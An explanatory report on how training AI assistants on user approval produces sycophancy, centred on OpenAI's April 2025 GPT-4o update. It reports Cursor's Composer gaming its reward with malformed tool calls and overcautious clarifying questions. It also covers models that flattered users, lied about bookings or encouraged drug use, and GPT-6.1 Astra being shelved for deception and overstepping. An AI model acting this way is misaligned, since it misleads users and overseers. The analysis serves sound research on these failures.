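The assistant's tone also became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, but the A/B test counted hearts, so it did not show whether users received more false answers.

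### Training a coding agent on live edits

Cursor, which makes a code editor, used the suggestions that users accepted or rejected to train a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). It later used a similar method to train the editor's agent, Composer (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). For each update, Cursor collects users' reactions, updates the model, checks it on stored tests and releases it, all in about five hours.

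In an A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor gives no margins of error. These signals are probably better than hearts as measures of quality, because a developer can run the code and delete an edit that fails. But an edit with a hidden bug also stays in the code until someone finds the bug.

Composer learned two ways to exploit the scoring. One was to send badly formed commands to its tools on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor originally dropped examples with such commands from the training data, so they didn't lower the model's score. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

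Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This resembles the unnecessary refusals that Shopify's Sidekick learned. Some clarifying questions are useful, but nothing in the scoring discouraged asking too many. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward, which stabilized the editing rate.

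Cursor argues that such tricks are less likely to work on real users, because people trying to finish their work notice when the model cheats. That seems right for faults users can see. But Cursor caught the excessive questions by monitoring the editing rate, so even in this case it could not rely on the reward alone.

### Which remedies worked

Wen and colleagues got the best results when they rewarded correct answers directly. The model became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often. But this method requires knowing the right answer to every training question, and companies often train on approval because they don't have those answers.

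Mixing in other rewards was less reliable. Meta's models trained on heart reactions were also rewarded for helpfulness and safety, but they still learned to say goodbye. Giving hearts less weight reduced the goodbyes but also lost about two-thirds of the gain in hearts. Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness.

Williams and colleagues mixed general safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the model's harmful advice decreased only slightly. But its scores on public safety tests improved, so the added examples mostly made the problem harder to detect.

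Filtering the training data had mixed results. The same researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully. This often reduced the harm, and in the booking experiment it stopped the model from falsely claiming success. But the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Meta's attempt to filter out hearts given to unsafe replies helped only marginally.

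Delayed ratings look promising for errors that users eventually discover. A traveler who finds out at the airport that there is no booking is unlikely to rate the assistant well. Cursor expects feedback to become clearer as its agent takes on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result. But a delay helps only if the harm appears before users give their rating. In another of the simulated settings, users considered trying something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the assistant again after deciding. Those who had gone ahead were enjoying it so far and gave higher ratings, so the model learned to play down the risks.

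Models that had learned to encourage drug use and lie about bookings often scored about the same on public sycophancy tests as they had before training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores, probably because the tests lacked the clues that triggered the behavior. An LLM judge that read replies to the training prompts recognized open encouragement of harm but often missed subtler steering. A company would therefore need to test its own prompts with a range of simulated customers, including vulnerable ones.

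A team that can't retrain its vendor's model may try to reduce sycophancy by changing the prompt. *FIGS* (2026) tested this on eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Telling the models to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven also became significantly more likely to withhold validation the user deserved. About half of these new failures were severe. On a smaller set of conversations, an accuracy prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still caused this problem in two of four models. A test that counts only excessive agreement would have missed the new failures.

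### What simulation leaves uncertain

In the experiments with simulated users, researchers decided what those users would reward. Williams and colleagues admit that the setting in which users enjoy the harmful activity is unrealistic. Their results show that a model can learn to target a small group, but they did not measure how many real customers would reward harmful answers or whether those customers would be as easy to identify from their messages. Testing this on real people would be expensive and, in a setting such as drug use, unethical.

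Most of the models in these experiments were also small by current standards. Newer models may resist some of these pressures because they can find the right answer more often, which leaves less to gain from a persuasive wrong one. But they may also be better at working out what a particular user wants to hear.

### Why approval does not always produce flattery

Training on user approval reinforces whatever a product's users approve of. Meta AI's users approved of friendly goodbyes, among other things, and Cursor's approved of code worth keeping. Shapira and colleagues showed that even when people generally prefer agreement, training need not increase sycophancy if a minority of comparisons strongly favor correcting the user.

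Sycophancy can also have other causes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether it is present before training on preferences. A 2023 study found it in models at that stage, but an attempt to reproduce the result on OpenAI's models failed. A company that never trains on its users' reactions should therefore still test for sycophancy.

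The effect of training on user approval depends mostly on what users can check. With the same kind of preference reward, the original model learned little except how to persuade, while the model that could read the full story became more accurate. Customers using a support assistant can see whether a refund arrived, but they often can't tell whether a warranty explanation is right. Training on all their ratings could make the assistant more accurate about refunds and more persuasive about warranties. A team could instead train only on ratings from customers who could check the answer, and have staff grade the other answers against the policy. None of these experiments tested that combination.

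## Case history: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company had trained the new version partly on users' ratings, and a small group of test users liked it. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the unusually detailed account OpenAI published on May 2.

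### How OpenAI tested an update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, staff tried many small training changes separately and then combined them in a single model. They first trained the model on examples of ideal replies. They then used reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that scored the model's replies on whether they were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

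Each candidate then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Stored tests of math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff who spent time talking with it |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm that a malicious user could cause, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health |
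| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, choices between two replies, and usage |

A failed safety test could block a release. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress over time.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. But as Fortune pointed out, OpenAI had already warned against it in the Model Spec, instructing the assistant not to act like "a sponge that doles out praise". Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

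### Good numbers and uneasy testers

The April update combined several changes, including changes to the model's use of user feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers, however, thought the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The company weighed these impressions against the good results and chose to release the update.

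The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of what had happened, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

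The A/B test may have accurately measured how users responded at the time. People may enjoy praise in a few conversations and tire of it later, or find it less flattering once they learn that everyone gets the same. Or perhaps most users still liked the update and only a minority complained. OpenAI has not said whether thumbs ratings fell after the release, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

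A small test would also have missed rare but serious harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about seven people in a test group of 10,000. Even if the test had tracked these signs and a new version had doubled the number to 14, the difference from a control group of the same size would not have been statistically significant.

### HH and the version that replaced it

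Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision for The New York Times. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously. Engineers had made many candidates for the April update and kept the few that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the replies of one candidate, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily.

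Return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI by then. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that tracking usage closely was controversial when the company began doing it in early 2023. Some colleagues asked him why it mattered whether people used the product.

The objections to HH came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member said the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

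That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if staff used the word in the channel but not in their formal test reports. The discrepancy matters because managers can do little with a report that a model feels off, but they could have checked a complaint about excessive praise by asking HH to assess some bad business ideas. After the release, a user proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" to ChatGPT, which replied that the idea "has potential".

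The rollback removed the most sycophantic version of GPT-4o and returned hundreds of millions of people to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved at math, science and coding.

OpenAI received a warning in March, before HH existed, when Altman and other executives got puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it probably explains few of these cases. The cases also don't establish how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, since some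 of these people might have become ill anyway.

### Training on side-by-side choices

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies as well as on thumbs ratings. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that a shift toward user feedback had helped make the model sycophantic. Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reposted the article at length, including a description of the method from people involved in the training. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed a user two replies to the same request and recorded which one the user preferred. OpenAI turned these choices into a training signal, an approach staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

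Early versions of GPT-4o with heavy training of this kind improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, according to people who worked on the model. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two models. OpenAI also ran its own similar comparisons and called the result the "win rate".

The training and the test therefore relied on the same kind of judgment, so a model that learned to flatter users could win more comparisons by doing so. A higher win rate cannot show whether the answers became more accurate. One person who worked on the model said developers could put users' preferences into the algorithm and "max out the score".

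Some employees had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. Engineers, encouraged by GPT-4o's popularity, kept using the signals in later updates. A person who worked on the model described its effect on daily active users as "a 'wow' bump".

Much of this account depends on people whom the two newspapers do not name.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Metrics looked good, some testers had doubts, and no release test covered sycophancy | OpenAI's own post |
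| Users preferred HH and returned to it more often | Four unnamed employees |
| Model Behavior said that HH felt off | One unnamed team member |
| The team opened a channel to discuss sycophancy | Three unnamed employees |
| OpenAI trained GPT-4o on side-by-side choices | Unnamed people involved in the training |
| Staff warned against overusing user signals | Unnamed people who worked on the model |

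The claims in the first row are the most reliable, because OpenAI had little reason to invent facts that made it look careless. The employees' accounts closely match OpenAI's post on the A/B test and the testers' doubts. The warnings about user signals are harder to assess because nobody has published them, so it is unclear how specific they were or who received them.

### Which change caused the sycophancy

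OpenAI's explanation changed within days. It first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. In the May 2 post, it blamed several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. It believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

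Changes that look harmless on their own can together make training encourage flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 10 points lower than a frank one, while the other signals score it 5 points higher. The flattering reply is then 5 points behind overall, so training discourages flattery. If a thumbs signal adds 3 points for flattery and a change in the data adds another 3, either change alone leaves the flattering reply 2 points behind. Both together put it 1 point ahead, so training begins to encourage flattery, and a team that checked each change separately would miss the reversal.

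Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, without naming a source, that OpenAI's teams examined HH after the rollback and found that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. This simpler explanation is compatible with the earlier one, since giving user feedback more weight reduces the influence of everything else. The two differ on whether the feedback would have caused the problem without the other changes.

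The history of GG, the March version, suggests that the new thumbs signal was not the whole cause. OpenAI says the April update introduced this signal, yet Altman considered GG sycophantic too. Training on side-by-side choices could explain the sycophancy of both versions, if the people who spoke to the Journal are right that such training had shaped GPT-4o from early on. Or GG might have been sycophantic for a reason unrelated to user feedback.

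It isn't clear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. Willison (2025), a software developer, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used them this way before, after collecting them for a couple of years. But OpenAI said in its first explanation that it usually taught its models with thumbs ratings. The April update may have turned the ratings into a reward in a new way, or given them a larger role.

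OpenAI could settle much of this by retraining HH several times, leaving out a different change each time, and measuring how sycophantic each version was. Its post includes no such results. It also omits the identity of the primary reward signal, the weight of the thumbs signal, and the margin by which HH won its A/B test. The training experiments described earlier show that learning from user approval can produce this kind of behavior, so user feedback is a plausible cause, but they cannot show how much it contributed to HH's sycophancy.

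The release decision is much better documented than the training. OpenAI released the update because its metrics were favorable, despite unfavorable reports from experienced staff. That was a mistake regardless of what made the model sycophantic.

### How far the case applies to other companies

Most companies that build LLM applications do not train their own models, so they can't repeat the training error exactly, but they can repeat the release decision. A company that writes two prompts for a vendor's model and keeps the one with more thumbs-up ratings may also choose the more flattering version, and it may have no one like the Model Behavior team to object.

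ChatGPT also differs from many products in what people ask it. OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. Praise can do a lot of harm in response to such requests. A tool that extracts dates from invoices has few opportunities to flatter its users, although an assistant that settles customers' complaints may side with them too readily.

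One case can't show how often this happens. The update became public knowledge because users noticed the flattery at once and shared examples. A company whose assistant became slightly more agreeable with each release might never have to publish an explanation. Many companies may also have used thumbs ratings without trouble and had no reason to write about it. The case does show that several kinds of test give little protection when none of them measures the fault and some reward it, even at a company like OpenAI, which had more resources for testing than almost any other company that builds on language models.

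### The promise to block releases

In its May 2 post, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It said it would act on proxy measurements or staff impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, let some volunteers try new versions early, and tell users about small updates as well as large ones. According to the Journal article that Low reposted, the company later said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence.

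About a month after the promise, OpenAI withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. Automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The company acted quickly, but it was responding to something that software could count, and users already had the model.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. But many users complained that it was cold, and some felt that they had lost a friend, which made GPT-5 a harder case for a company that watched its user numbers. Roytburg (2025) reported that Altman conceded OpenAI had botched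 the launch. The company gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again.

Expert reviewers and vocal users thus disagreed about GPT-5, whereas the Model Behavior team and the most vocal users had both objected to HH's flattery. Users complained that HH was too warm and that GPT-5 wasn't warm enough, though these may have been different users. Some may also have objected to GPT-5's blunt tone rather than its honesty, and a model can be friendly without endorsing everything users say. A count of complaints doesn't distinguish objections to tone from objections to honesty, so a team that responds by making the model warmer needs to check that the model hasn't also become more sycophantic.

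### More daily users and more user signals

In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could therefore become friendlier again. The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He wrote that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

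Altman went further in early December, when he declared a "code red" over competition from Google. In a memo, he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and gave first place on LM Arena as an example of what he wanted. Schechner and colleagues report that he thought the company had dealt with the worst aspects of this approach and could now benefit from its effect on engagement. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, read the memo as a decision to pursue engagement even if it made the models more sycophantic.

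That reading goes beyond the evidence. A company can train on user signals and still refuse to release a model that flatters people, if its other rewards and its tests are strong enough. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can be warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable". But the more a model learns from user approval, the more those tests matter. OpenAI's assurance would be much easier to judge if the company published sycophancy scores alongside the weight it gives to user feedback.

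OpenAI's release notes from 2026 describe changes based on what users liked. In January, the company shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time at some settings because users preferred faster replies. In March, it said that GPT-5.3 Instant gave more accurate answers with fewer unnecessary caveats, and that the update directly reflected user feedback. Less than two weeks later, it reduced the model's use of teasers such as "You'll never believe…".

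Each of these could be an improvement, but user feedback alone would not prove it. Someone who asks for fewer caveats may be tired of pointless warnings, or may dislike hearing that the answer is uncertain. OpenAI would have to check whether the remaining caveats still appeared on the answers most likely to be wrong. A teaser can invite another message without making the reply more useful. The notes don't explain where the teasers came from.

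### Whether returning users show that ChatGPT is useful

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, told the Times that the company looks at whether users come back because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to return to. This defense is reasonable in many cases, since people can choose other chatbots.

Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, sees a danger in training chatbots to keep people coming back. In 2020, she tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the later harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, likened the pursuit of engagement to social media, which he blames for a mental health crisis among its users.

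HH is a strong argument against relying on return visits. If the four employees are right, people came back to it more often, but OpenAI decided within days of the release that it was a worse product. The earlier evidence on return visits suggested that people can come back because a product is useful or because it is pleasant, and a usage dashboard counts both. Steyer's comparison with social media is less conclusive, since people also use ChatGPT to write code and draft letters, and may return because it does those tasks well.

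### GPT-4o's retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, although business customers could keep it in customized assistants until April 3. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this could be about 100,000 people. Some begged Altman to keep the model, and others tried to recreate it through OpenAI's API.

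The 0.1% figure probably understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it, because only paying subscribers had been able to select it since August 2025. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.

This small group also influenced other people's versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI said that feedback from subscribers who preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and the settings that let users choose a friendlier tone. With these settings, people who want warmth can have it without OpenAI imposing it on everyone. But someone who chooses a friendly tone has not necessarily asked for agreement, so the company would need to test each setting separately for sycophancy.

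### GPT-6.1 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI was testing for more of the behavior it had once only tracked. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers deception, simulated conversations about mental health, and hallucinations in cases that users had flagged. Testing flagged cases is a safer use of feedback than rewarding whatever users like, because someone can establish the right answer.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*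 that the company had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks that a model completes without human help.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not make it. The release of HH supports part of this argument, because the people who approved it worked for a company that gained from higher usage. But an outside reviewer who had seen only HH's test results might well have approved it too.

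OpenAI also faced outside pressure on safety. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) links the delay to a wider industry push to slow the development of autonomous systems until safety measures catch up. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's new procedures, which include alignment tests and close monitoring when its own staff use a model. The company had strengthened its safeguards after a July security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

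In May 2025 OpenAI had promised to treat certain faults, including deception, as reasons to block a release, and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise. The decision was easier than the one about HH in at least one respect, because GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly on formal alignment tests, whereas the only evidence against HH before its release was the judgment of the people who had talked with it.
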